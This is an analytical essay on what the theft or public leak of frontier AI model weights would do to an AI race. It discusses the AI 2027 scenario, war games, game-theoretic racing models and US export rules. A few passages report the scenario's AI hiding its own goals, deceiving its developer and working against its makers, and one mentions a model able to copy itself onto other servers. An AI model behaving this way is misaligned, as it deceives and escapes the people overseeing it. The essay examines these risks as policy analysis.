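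The theft matters again in September, when researchers find signs that a later model, Agent-4, is pursuing goals of its own and hiding them. The safety team wants to stop using it. Others reply that DeepCent is only two months behind and that pausing alone could give China the lead. In one of the story's two endings, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. By November DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and China offers major concessions in return for a joint pause. The president refuses because the United States is winning.

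*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the scenario to illustrate that leaked weights can wipe out a safety advantage. The scenario is fiction, so it can't be evidence for this claim. Abiri's better evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, without any known theft of weights. If leads disappear that quickly anyway, stolen weights are only one of several reasons a country can't count on keeping its lead.

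### What the authors estimated and what they chose

The claim that China could steal the weights has the most support. Dean (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Security Forecast* that OpenAI and Anthropic would stay at roughly the second of RAND's five security levels until 2026, partly because around 1,000 employees at such companies used the weights in their daily research. Dean thought that getting from the third level to the fifth would take about a year, even with top-priority government help. Most professionals polled at AI security workshops expected a state to steal a leading American model before 2030. In August 2026, Anthropic admitted that no frontier developer could yet keep out the most capable states.

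Some of Dean's other numbers are closer to guesses. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the American employees with access to the most valuable research secrets are passing them to China, and that this share rises to 1% in 2026. The 0.5% is based on the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff.

The chip figures in *AI 2027* are so far consistent with outside estimates. The scenario put China's stock at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s in mid-2025 and 3 million a year later, and Epoch AI's estimates imply about 2 million at the end of 2025.

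The scenario's events are mostly narrative choices. The estimates don't require China to steal Agent-2 in February or OpenBrain to notice the same morning. Dean's forecast has the US government finding out within a month. The failure of the American cyberattacks, the 6–4 vote, and the decision to have China steal weights only once are also narrative choices. AI 2027 justifies the single theft on the grounds that OpenBrain afterwards closes most of its fast outside connections, so copying the next model would take more than three months, but it considers a second theft very plausible and calls the choice a toss-up.

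In July 2025, the authors moved their median forecast for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers to about a year and a half later. That November, they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, but that their medians were somewhat later. A later scenario from the AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, keeps the theft of Agent-2 but puts OpenBrain only about a month ahead of its American competitors.

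Slower progress would change the value of a theft, because a two-month lead would represent less research and there would be more time for China to try again and for developers of open-weight models to catch up.

### The missing open models

In *AI 2027*, an open-weight model matches an older OpenBrain model in early 2026, and the scenario doesn't mention it again. The post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"...* is therefore almost right to argue that the scenario leaves out models anyone can download.

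The critic's main point is that if open models are a year behind, a model that frightens its developers in 2027 would have a public equivalent in 2028. Some people would run that model without safeguards or deliberately let it act on its own, and North Korea, Iran and Russia would have it too. A slowdown at the leading laboratories could make this worse, because the world would wait longer for the superintelligent systems that are supposed to provide protection.

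Kokotajlo replied that a year is so long during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, that "it means irrelevance". A small laboratory might publish an equivalent of the February 2027 model in 2028, but governments and companies would by then have far more capable systems. These systems would probably find any terrorists using the published model, and could limit the damage if they did not. Kokotajlo also doubted that many groups want to build a deadly virus and lack only the expertise, but would worry much more if someone could identify ten, and twice described these views as "not confident".

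The disagreement is mostly about how fast AI improves once it does most of the research. A year-old model is badly outclassed if a laboratory makes a year of progress every month, but the critic is right if progress stays closer to its present speed. Kokotajlo's reply also assumes that the strongest systems are on the defenders' side, which is not true in the scenario's race ending, where the leading model works against its makers.

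The scenario's lag may also be too long. Most estimates from 2026 put open-weight models three to eight months behind closed ones. With that lag, the public would have an equivalent of Agent-2 between the spring and autumn of 2027, during the story's main events. The lag could grow again if the leading companies used their best models only for their own research, as OpenBrain does.

Open models might also disappear from the story because governments restrict them. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander (2025), a co-author of the scenario, expects this to happen once AI masters cyberwarfare, unless developers can guarantee that nobody can train the models to hack. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026 even though it could occasionally complete a simulated attack on a company network, so the restriction had not arrived by then.

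Neither reason would help much against a leak. A leaked model has no lag on the day it appears, and a government has no chance to refuse permission because nobody asks for it.

### What happened in 43 war games

War games let people try many versions of such a scenario. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among branches of a technology tree that leads to AI as transformative as the steam engine. The policy actions can be almost anything, from a treaty to a blockade.

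Teams can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for military strength, cyber power, diplomatic influence and money. Whether a team manages to steal a rival's research depends on both teams' cyber power and a dice roll.

The facilitators recall theft of weights or research secrets as "one of the most common things seen in all games". They give no count to support this impression and do not separate theft of weights from theft of secrets. The victims often learned late in the game that a rival had copied what they had spent years building.

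Late thefts sometimes led to cyber or military attacks and sometimes pushed the two sides to negotiate. In other games nobody reacted and both sides deployed their most advanced AI, and a separate dice roll decided whether each system was safe. The most dangerous games were often those in which one side led in AI and the other in cyber power, because a single theft could suddenly reverse their positions in the race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider poor security one of the most likely triggers of a conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race.

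Safety was poor even without a theft. Facilitators gave almost every team that reached the most advanced AI the option to delay it over safety concerns, but none did. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly, someone usually cheated.

Players apparently learned to take computer security more seriously. A game like this is good at revealing moves that planners have overlooked, but it cannot show how likely those moves are. The rules make theft easy to think of, because cyber power is one of the few scores a team has and secret actions are always available. Players also risk nothing by ordering an attack. They were mostly young, educated Europeans and North Americans, often with an interest in AI risk, so the Chinese government in these games usually behaves as such people imagine it would.

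The 43 sessions were also not independent tests, because the same three facilitators designed the game, decided the outcomes, compared notes and wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 sessions. *AI 2027* drew on its own tabletop exercises and was written by people who already worried about an AI race. The scenario and the games both feature theft and escalation, but for these reasons their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

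Intelligence Rising provides even less evidence about a public leak. It has no teams for Europe, Russia or criminal groups, and the paper on the game lists its neglect of open-model companies such as Meta and Mistral as a limitation. The closest parallel is games in which the teams made all their research public, after which the companies almost always raced one another to build on it.

### The same story with a public leak

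Neither the scenario nor the war games include a public leak of a leading model, so the following is a thought experiment. Suppose events follow *AI 2027* until February 2027, when someone posts Agent-2's weights online instead of secretly sending them to China.

The scenario's figures for August 2027 give a rough idea of who could use the model:

| Owner of the chips | Share of world AI computing power | Has Agent-2 after the theft | Has Agent-2 after a leak |
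|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| China | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Other US companies | 50% | No | Yes |
| Everyone else | 20% | No | Yes |

After the theft in AI 2027, the American side has twice as much computing power as China for running Agent-2. It could have seven times as much if the weights leaked publicly instead, because OpenBrain's American competitors could run the model too. They would gain about five months, since in the scenario they build something nearly as good by July. China gets the same file in both cases, so a leak could be worse than theft for OpenBrain but better for the United States in its rivalry with China. The sevenfold advantage is an upper limit, because the competitors need many of their chips for their own products and would hesitate to use OpenBrain's property. OpenBrain could license the model to them, or the government could press it to do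 so.

Other countries would gain more from a leak than either superpower. In the story, Russia tries to steal Agent-2 and fails. It does steal research secrets, but they are of little use because it has no major AI project. A finished model would be useful to it immediately. OpenBrain has kept Britain's AI Security Institute uninformed by promising to share models only before an outside release. After a leak, the institute could test Agent-2 itself.

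Both governments would know about the leak within hours, and each would know that the other had the model. That removes one source of miscalculation, since the victim of a secret theft has to guess what the thief obtained. But a public leak could create another if it were unclear who was responsible. The signs of a state operation are "unmistakable" in *AI 2027*, but nobody has ever publicly identified the Shadow Brokers, and Washington might blame Beijing for a leak by a disgruntled employee. Retaliation would also achieve less, because sabotaging DeepCent would leave every other copy untouched.

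In AI 2027, the public learns how advanced OpenBrain's secret models are only in October, when a whistleblower talks to the press. Congress then issues subpoenas and allied governments demand a pause. OpenBrain could not hide a public leak of its weights, so a leak would bring that reaction forward by eight months, before OpenBrain has built the model that deceives it. Stopping then would be safer and would mean giving up less, though officials could also use the leak to argue that the country must hurry.

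The argument about China's lead would be weaker, at least in principle. OpenBrain's closest competitors would be American companies with five times China's computing power, and the US government can order American companies to pause but has no such authority over DeepCent.

The risk of misuse is the strongest reason to prefer the theft to a public release. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human hackers, and OpenBrain's tests suggest that it could copy itself and survive on other people's servers. A government that stole the model would have reason to use it carefully, but some of the people who downloaded a public copy would have no such reason. Their attacks would come while American and Chinese forces were already on alert, and either government might mistake a criminal's attack for one by the other.

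The danger also depends heavily on which model leaks. In July OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini through its own servers. American officials believe that terrorists who got its weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. At that point even China would be safer if it had stolen the model and kept it secret than if everyone had a copy.

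## Whether losing exclusive access speeds up or slows down a race

In *AI 2027*, the theft of a leading model makes both governments more afraid of losing and less willing to pause. Some people who worry about AI races expect the opposite, because they think nobody would gain much by rushing to build the best model if every rival could get it.

Trevor Levin and Oliver Habryka set out the two positions in an exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Levin (tlevin), who then worked for a funder of AI safety research, had proposed requiring developers to disclose the existence of any model that could greatly speed up AI research and to protect it from theft. He wrote that if such a model got out, several developers would be under enormous pressure to hurry through the most dangerous stage. Habryka, who helps run the forum, questioned whether preventing theft would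 reduce that pressure.

### What each side claims

Habryka's main argument is that fear of a rival's hidden lead can drive a race. Suppose two countries have equally good AI, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is far ahead. If falling far behind would be a disaster, each will invest more to be safe. Each then sees the other investing more and does the same. Countries that could run each other's models would not have to guess. Habryka therefore suspected that "the best equilibrium is major nations being able to access competing models".

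He also argued that a sprint is less tempting if everyone else can catch up almost immediately. Habryka thought this mattered less than the information, and was unsure whether better security would make a race better or worse overall.

Someone suggested that a developer could keep its weights private and let rivals test the model through its servers. Habryka replied that the rivals could not be sure they were seeing the strongest model at full strength. A leak has a similar weakness, because it proves what the developer had on one date but not what it has built since.

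Levin disputed the comparison with nuclear weapons because copying a rival's model gives a country both the model and a tool for building the next one, whereas counting a rival's warheads adds nothing to its own arsenal. Habryka agreed that this was an important argument against proliferation. He found it "very scary" that more of the world's chips could run the best model to do AI research, though he thought this might not make the race any worse. Levin added that a country with several thousand warheads gains little from more, while a country that obtains a powerful model and stops developing AI could lose everything to one that continues.

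Another participant pointed out that the order of events matters. In one scenario, a company with weak security builds a model that makes AI research ten times as fast, and China steals it. The US government then secures the company, so China can't steal the next model. The American lead has shrunk, but the next model is again worth racing for. Habryka doubted that anyone could secure a company against a determined state, which he thought would be unprecedented.

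### Levin's example, with the ranges corrected

Levin supported his side with an example in which a leading country has an AI that automates 90% of AI research. The country is two steps from superintelligence, and each step takes four months at full speed. A rival with the same weights but a fifth of the computing power needs 20 months per step. Without the weights, the rival would first need about 18 months to build an equally good system, with an 80% range of 12 to 24 months.

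Neither country knows the step times exactly, but each knows more about its own project. Levin gives these 80% ranges for a single step:

| | Leader's step | Rival's step |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's estimate | 2–8 months | 5–80 months |
| Rival's estimate | 1–16 months | 10–40 months |

Levin then applies the ranges for one step to the whole distance, which is two steps. In his account, the leader believes the rival will reach superintelligence in 5 to 80 months, and the rival believes the leader will do so in 1 to 16. If a slow first step means a slow second one, the correct ranges are 10 to 160 months and 2 to 32.

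The correction does not change the odds, because it doubles both countries' times. But Levin's claim that both would think it "easily possible" for the rival to win seems too strong. If the ranges come from lognormal distributions, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, and the two countries' times are independent, each country would give the rival about a 9% chance. The chance is lower if the same technical obstacles slow both countries. Even so, a 9% chance might frighten a government that considers losing almost as bad as extinction.

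The correction matters more for the time the leader has for caution. Levin's leader plans for the worst end of the ranges, so it counts on 5 months if the rival has the weights and 12 + 5 = 17 if it doesn't. With two steps, these become 10 months and 12 + 10 = 22. The leader needs 8 months at full speed, or 16 if it gives half its computing power to safety work and its progress slows in proportion. Levin's conclusion still holds after the correction, because the leader has time for the 16-month option if the rival has to build its own model, but not if the rival has the weights. In the first case, the leader now has 6 months to spare instead of 1.

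At the central estimates, the leader could afford the slowdown either way. The rival would need 40 months with the weights and 58 without them. How much depends on the leak is largely a matter of how many chips each side has. If the leader has *r* times the rival's computing power, the rival finishes after 8*r* months with the weights and 8*r* + 18 without them. Subtracting the 8 months that the leader needs gives its spare time:

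| Leader's computing power relative to rival's | Spare months if the rival has the weights | Spare months if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 18 |
| 2 times | 8 | 26 |
| 5 times | 32 | 50 |
| 10 times | 72 | 90 |

In every row, the leader loses 18 months because of the leak. That is all of its spare time if the two sides have equal computing power, but only a fifth if the leader has ten times as much. The first rows probably overstate the loss, since a rival with more chips would also need less than 18 months to build its own model.

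The United States has roughly five times China's high-end computing power, but a single American company has a much smaller advantage over China, and perhaps none over its closest American competitor. A leak would therefore put more pressure on a company than on its government.

Chips also protect a leader less if research does not speed up in proportion to computing power. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research, so a rival with a fifth of the leader's computing power is 2.2 times slower, not five times. With the weights, the rival would finish in about 18 months, rather than the 40 it would need if it were five times slower, leaving the leader 10 spare months. Without the weights, the leader would have 28.

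### Does better security encourage racing?

If shared access removes the reward for racing, keeping weights secure might encourage racing. *Peter Jordan's quick takes* makes this argument by comparing two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, no company or country would gain much by paying to train one. If theft were impossible, whoever first built human-level AI could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be huge. Jordan infers that each improvement in security makes racing more attractive.

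He also noticed that this reasoning doesn't explain why investors had just given OpenAI $40 billion to build human-level AI when states could almost certainly steal its models.

Theft by a state probably costs investors little. A state that keeps a stolen model secret does not sell it to the developer's customers, who also pay for more than the weights. In 2026 investors put $65 billion into Anthropic a few months after the company had said that its security standard did not cover state programmes targeting it. Poor security has not stopped private companies from racing, and better security probably would not make them race much harder.

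A public leak is different because customers could use the model too. The post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race*, by the blogger jessicata, models this case by assuming that customers pay only for the difference in value between a closed model and the best free one. It concludes that better free models either reduce a company's incentive to build a stronger closed model or have no effect on it.

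Under the formula, a leak of a developer's own best model does not change how much the developer gains from its next upgrade. Suppose the best free model is worth $10 a day to a customer, the developer's model is worth $20, and its planned upgrade would be worth $30. The developer earns $10 now and would earn $20 after the upgrade, so the upgrade adds $10. If its current model leaks, the developer earns nothing now and would earn $10 after the upgrade, so the upgrade still adds $10.

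A leak gives a weaker competitor less reason to continue. If its AI model is worth $15 and its upgrade would be worth $25, the upgrade adds $10 before the leak but only $5 afterwards. This economic model leaves out training costs, however, which the competitor might reduce by building on the leaked weights. It also does not apply to governments, which don't need to earn money from AI. A government that wants to be ahead may respond to a leak by spending more to restore its lead.

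*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies the argument about theft to states. People who favour racing usually assume that the first country to build human-level AI, or AGI, will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this because the advantage may require a large lead, and a country can't build one if its rivals keep stealing its models. Rivals could also sabotage its data centres.

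They express the argument in payoffs, which show only the order of each country's preferences:

| What the country and its rival do | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After also doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

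In the first column, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the last column, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but it should still race if it expects the rival to race, because 1 is better than 0. Two countries that distrust each other could therefore race even though both would prefer not to.

The tables may understate the effect of theft. They leave the payoff for the country that falls behind at 0, but a country that can steal the winner's model would do better than that. If its payoff rose above 1, holding back would be better even against a rival that races. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call their own case inconclusive, partly because AI may help developers improve their security. The argument also depends on rivals being able to steal each new model, so a single leak would not be enough.

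### How a lead pays for safety

A formal version of Levin's side of the argument predates the exchange. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

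A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It will hold back as long as

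*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is lower. A bigger lead allows more safety, and more enmity allows less.

With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.5. If a leak halves the lead to 0.2, safety falls to 0.25 and the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 75%, which is Levin's argument in its simplest form.

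Habryka's argument about the prize also fits this formula. If rivals can copy whatever the winner builds, losing is less bad, so *e* should fall as well. Suppose that leaks are so common that the lead halves to 0.2 but enmity falls to 0.3. The leader's safety level then rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Leaks raise the safety level only if they reduce the cost of losing by a larger proportion than they reduce the lead. A single leak early in the race reduces the lead but probably has little effect on the cost of losing at the end.

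A leak may also bring more teams close to the leader's level. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the leader's average lead with *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). The average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five, so on average the leader can maintain only half as much safety and still stay ahead, unless it was already at the maximum.

The effect of information is less intuitive. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams tend to take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting safety, while a team that knows nothing has less reason to gamble. The formulas give these average probabilities of disaster for two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1:

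| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Real developers know roughly how good their own models are, so the last two rows are the relevant comparison for a leak. In this example, learning about the rival makes no difference between bitter enemies and makes a race between milder rivals safer. This gives Habryka some support, though the model does not include the spiral of fear he describes. In the model, each team chooses once without seeing the others' choices, no team can stop, and someone always finishes the race.

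Bostrom (2017) argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness about safety methods and goals is probably good, but that openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities could make competition tighter when advanced AI arrives. In a tight race, the leader loses its lead if it pauses or uses a safety method that makes its AI slower or weaker. Bostrom was writing about developers who share their work deliberately, but a leak would limit the leader's options in much the same way.

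### More competitors, or nothing left to win

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a single model to show how sharing can either speed up or slow down a race. In the model, several laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all of them, while finishing early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

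A laboratory will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. With *N* laboratories, the required monthly reduction is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start helps a laboratory win, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term grows with *N* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. If the laboratories chose one pace together, they would require only *r*.

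Gan applies the formula to the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field:

| Laboratories | Required reduction in danger per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
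| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3, with a common pace | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose the strength of the contest to fit them.

If a leak allowed a fourth laboratory to join the race, the others would speed up. But they would all slow down to the common pace if every laboratory published each discovery immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would have to take full account of the shared danger its research adds to, so the incentive to race would disappear.

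An actual leak would fall somewhere in between. It might add a fourth competitor but also make a head start less valuable, because everyone would expect the next model to leak too. In Gan's formula, the second effect outweighs the first if *κ* falls by more than about a quarter. A one-year head start currently multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. If leaks reduced that multiplier to less than 2, four laboratories would have less reason to race than three had before.

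One leaked model probably would not do that, since it doesn't reveal the developer's later discoveries. Gan makes a similar point about planned releases, which come late and leave out private research. Gan's model also excludes foreign rivals, who would receive the same publications.

### When rivals hide their progress

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Both firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, they can slow down purely to protect their profits, without any agreement or government order. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

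When the firms do restrain themselves, the one behind keeps racing, while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond safety and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Firms that are level both pause, unless they are already too far beyond safety. A leak that brought them level could therefore stop the follower from racing rather than set off a new race. This favours Habryka, but it depends on the assumption that neither firm can win outright, which Levin would reject. Under that assumption, a more capable AI brings higher profits but never the power to dominate the other firm.

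Restraint becomes harder in this model if a firm can hide its progress for some time, because a firm that breaks the mutual restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes a related model of two firms. With sufficiently precise monitoring, both always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

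These results support Habryka's view that fear of an unseen lead is dangerous, but they concern continuous monitoring, whereas a leak gives rivals one clear look at a developer's work. The developer is then likely to tighten its security, so rivals may know less than before about its next model.

Good information doesn't always end a race either. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence had concluded, partly from satellite photographs, that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. American leaders no longer feared being behind, but they also wanted to be well ahead.

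### Pauses and agreements between near equals

A leader can also use its lead to pause, alone or by agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a country catching up to the leader through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge. In the model, diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

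Gan represents better protection for research secrets by halving diffusion, which raises the 12 months to 14.9. If the leader uses all the extra time for a longer pause with safety research, the probability of a global catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%. A leak of the leader's best model instead closes the gap at once, so the leader can no longer pause without being overtaken.

The leader could still slow down a great deal once the two countries are level, because the follower would have nothing left to copy and would depend on its own research. In Gan's example, the follower has far fewer resources, so its research moves at only 13% of the leader's full speed, and the leader could slow to that rate and stay level. The figure depends on rough estimates of how far behind the follower is and how quickly it could catch up, but the example illustrates that copying a model does not give the follower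 the leader's ability to improve it.

A leak could do more damage to an agreement in which both countries pause. Each country has to be able to detect a secret restart and respond before it's too late. Gan gives cooperation a value of 2.5, undetected cheating 3.2, and an open race 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive if there is at least a 32% chance of catching it in time, because

0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5

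The less time a country has to respond, the more inspection it needs to reach 32%. At the start of the pause in the main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years it would need only 5.7 months. After about 19 months, inspection becomes too expensive to be worthwhile, and the agreement can no longer hold.

If the countries have equally capable AI, a secret restart puts the cheater ahead immediately. Whether an agreement is possible then depends on how big a lead must be to be decisive. For countries that also have equal computing power, Gan finds that an agreement could last about 12 months if dominating the other side takes a year's lead. If six months is enough, no agreement works at the assumed cost of inspection. Cheaper inspection would help in all these cases.

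A leak could, however, offset some of the harm from the shorter warning time if it made the two sides' prospects more equal. A country that is behind may refuse to freeze its position, and countries that are equal have less to argue about. Gan's main example assumes that both countries would share power equally if the agreement collapsed. When he gives the leader 55% instead, the weaker country has more reason to cheat, and the agreement lasts 11 months instead of 19.

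Firms can sometimes slow down without an agreement. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on a 2026 model in which a firm that convincingly commits to moving more slowly leads its competitors to slow down too. Gan, however, finds that competitors may not respond, or may even speed up, if the prize is small compared with what they already have. A leader that has just lost exclusive access to its model would probably find such a commitment harder to make, because it would have less room to wait and see whether others followed.

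### Preventing one actor from dominating

The danger discussed so far has mostly been an accident or loss of control in a hurried race. But a leader that wins slowly and carefully might still use its AI to rule everyone else. Bostrom distinguished the problem of controlling advanced AI from the political problem of who benefits from it. Openness may worsen the control problem but ease the political one, since it is harder for a small group to monopolise a technology that everyone has.

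*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that the existence of human-level AI will by default be secret for some months, known only to a few teams and to a company's leaders and security staff. During that time, outsiders would not know there was anything to object to. A leak would reveal the model's existence to them and give other companies and governments the same model. Levin shares part of this concern about secrecy. His proposal required disclosure as well as security because he was much more worried about a developer seizing power if it could work in secret.

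After a leak, whoever has the most chips could still run the most copies of the model, so power would remain unequal. A leak would protect others more if the leader's advantage comes from a better model than if it comes from more hardware. It might even help the largest owner of chips, which could be a cloud company or a government that had not built the best model itself.

A leak would also make a joint slowdown harder by adding people who have to agree to it. After the theft in *AI 2027*, the two holders of the stolen model together have 30% of the world's AI computing power. After a public leak, the owners of the other 70% could also use the model for research. An agreement between the two leaders would no longer be enough, because any holdout with enough chips could continue.

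The leader would also have less to offer rivals in return for accepting safety rules. A developer with an exclusive model can promise to share it or the income from it, but that promise is worth much less once rivals have the weights. They might trust the leader more, since it can no longer use that model to dominate them, but trust in an agreement still depends on what each side is building next.

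It may be possible to share knowledge without letting everyone race. *AI 2040 transparency plan* assumes that research secrets will probably leak to hidden projects, because they are so hard to protect from the strongest states. It therefore proposes making research completely transparent and preventing developers from discovering new secrets. Some data centres could run only approved models. This would keep much of what Habryka wants from shared access, but it relies on inspectors controlling the chips, and a leak shares a model without giving them that control.

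### When each side is right

Habryka's argument is strongest if leaks or thefts are so frequent that nobody expects to keep a model exclusive, rivals have a reasonably current view of each other's progress, and superior hardware isn't enough to dominate them. Winning the race then brings little advantage over losing it, so the leader's shrinking lead matters less. Today's poor security only partly meets the first condition. States can probably steal models, but no developer acts as if its next model will soon be available to everyone.

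Levin's argument fits a single leak better, especially if the developer then improves its security. The leak reduces the developer's lead, but the next model is still worth racing for. A leak does the most harm when the rivals have similar computing power, when the leaked model can do much of the work of building its successor, and when a small lead at the end could be decisive.

The argument also requires a leader that would have used its lead for caution, and this is its weakest part. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the leader always uses its lead for safety because it fears a disaster and knows exactly how much safety it can add and still win. Real leaders may underestimate the danger or use the time to get further ahead. No team in the *Intelligence Rising* war games chose to delay the most advanced AI. A leak can't reduce the caution of a leader that would have raced anyway,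 though it may still add competitors.

A leak of a commercial model today would probably not speed up or slow down the race much, because open-weight models are already only months behind and the leading companies replace their own models every few months. If the leaked model could automate most AI research, Levin is more likely to be right. The first such leak would almost certainly lead governments and companies to protect the next model much more carefully. Exclusive access would then be worth racing for again, but the company whose model leaked would not regain its lead.

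## Laws and emergency powers over model weights

If a leak made governments want tighter control of AI models, they would start with existing laws. The United States has twice applied export law to leading models. In January 2025 it published a general rule on their weights, and in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models. The June order worked within a day because Anthropic could switch the models off.

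### The export rule of January 2025

The first American export control on model weights came in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required companies to get a licence before sending certain weights abroad. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the new control category, 4E091, covered closed models that took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as multiplications) to train. If an H100 chip does about 400 trillion useful operations per second, 20,000 of them would take nearly five months to reach the threshold.

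Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that models whose weights anyone can download were exempt. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, another law firm, describes a further exemption for closed models above the threshold but less powerful than the best open-weight model. The reasoning is that a foreign buyer refused such a model could download a better one.

The rule also covered weights that a foreign company produced in a foreign data centre, if the data centre used advanced American chips. It still applied after someone had fine-tuned or quantised the weights. Companies from the United States and certain allies could store weights at secure sites in most countries without a licence. Customers abroad could keep using the models through accounts.

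The most useful provisions against a leak were the security conditions for approved foreign data centres. Operators had to limit how fast data could leave any system holding controlled weights. If a connection was fast enough to transfer the whole model out within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a two-terabyte model, that threshold is about 127 kilobytes per second.

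Nobody had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, that it would not enforce it. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists three documents that the bureau issued at the same time. All three were about chips, so nothing replaced the rule's control on model weights.

The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that it was still legally in effect. Because of this, and because the government has five years to pursue violations, the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule. The regulation that restricted remote access to chips formally repealed it on 19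 November 2026.

### Export law after a leak

An employee who posted controlled weights online would have broken the 2025 rule. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the bureau has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export. Deliberate violations carry up to 20 years in prison. But stealing trade secrets is already a crime, with a maximum of 10 years, or 15 if the theft benefits a foreign government, so the rule would have strengthened the deterrent only somewhat. It might have mattered more for accidents, because a company that carelessly releases its own weights hasn't stolen anything, but the government can still fine it for an export violation.

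Export law is much less useful against people who download the weights after a leak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. It is unclear whether weights uploaded by a thief would qualify for this exemption. If they did, anyone could share them without breaking export law. Otherwise, the government would face thousands of offenders, most of them anonymous or abroad.

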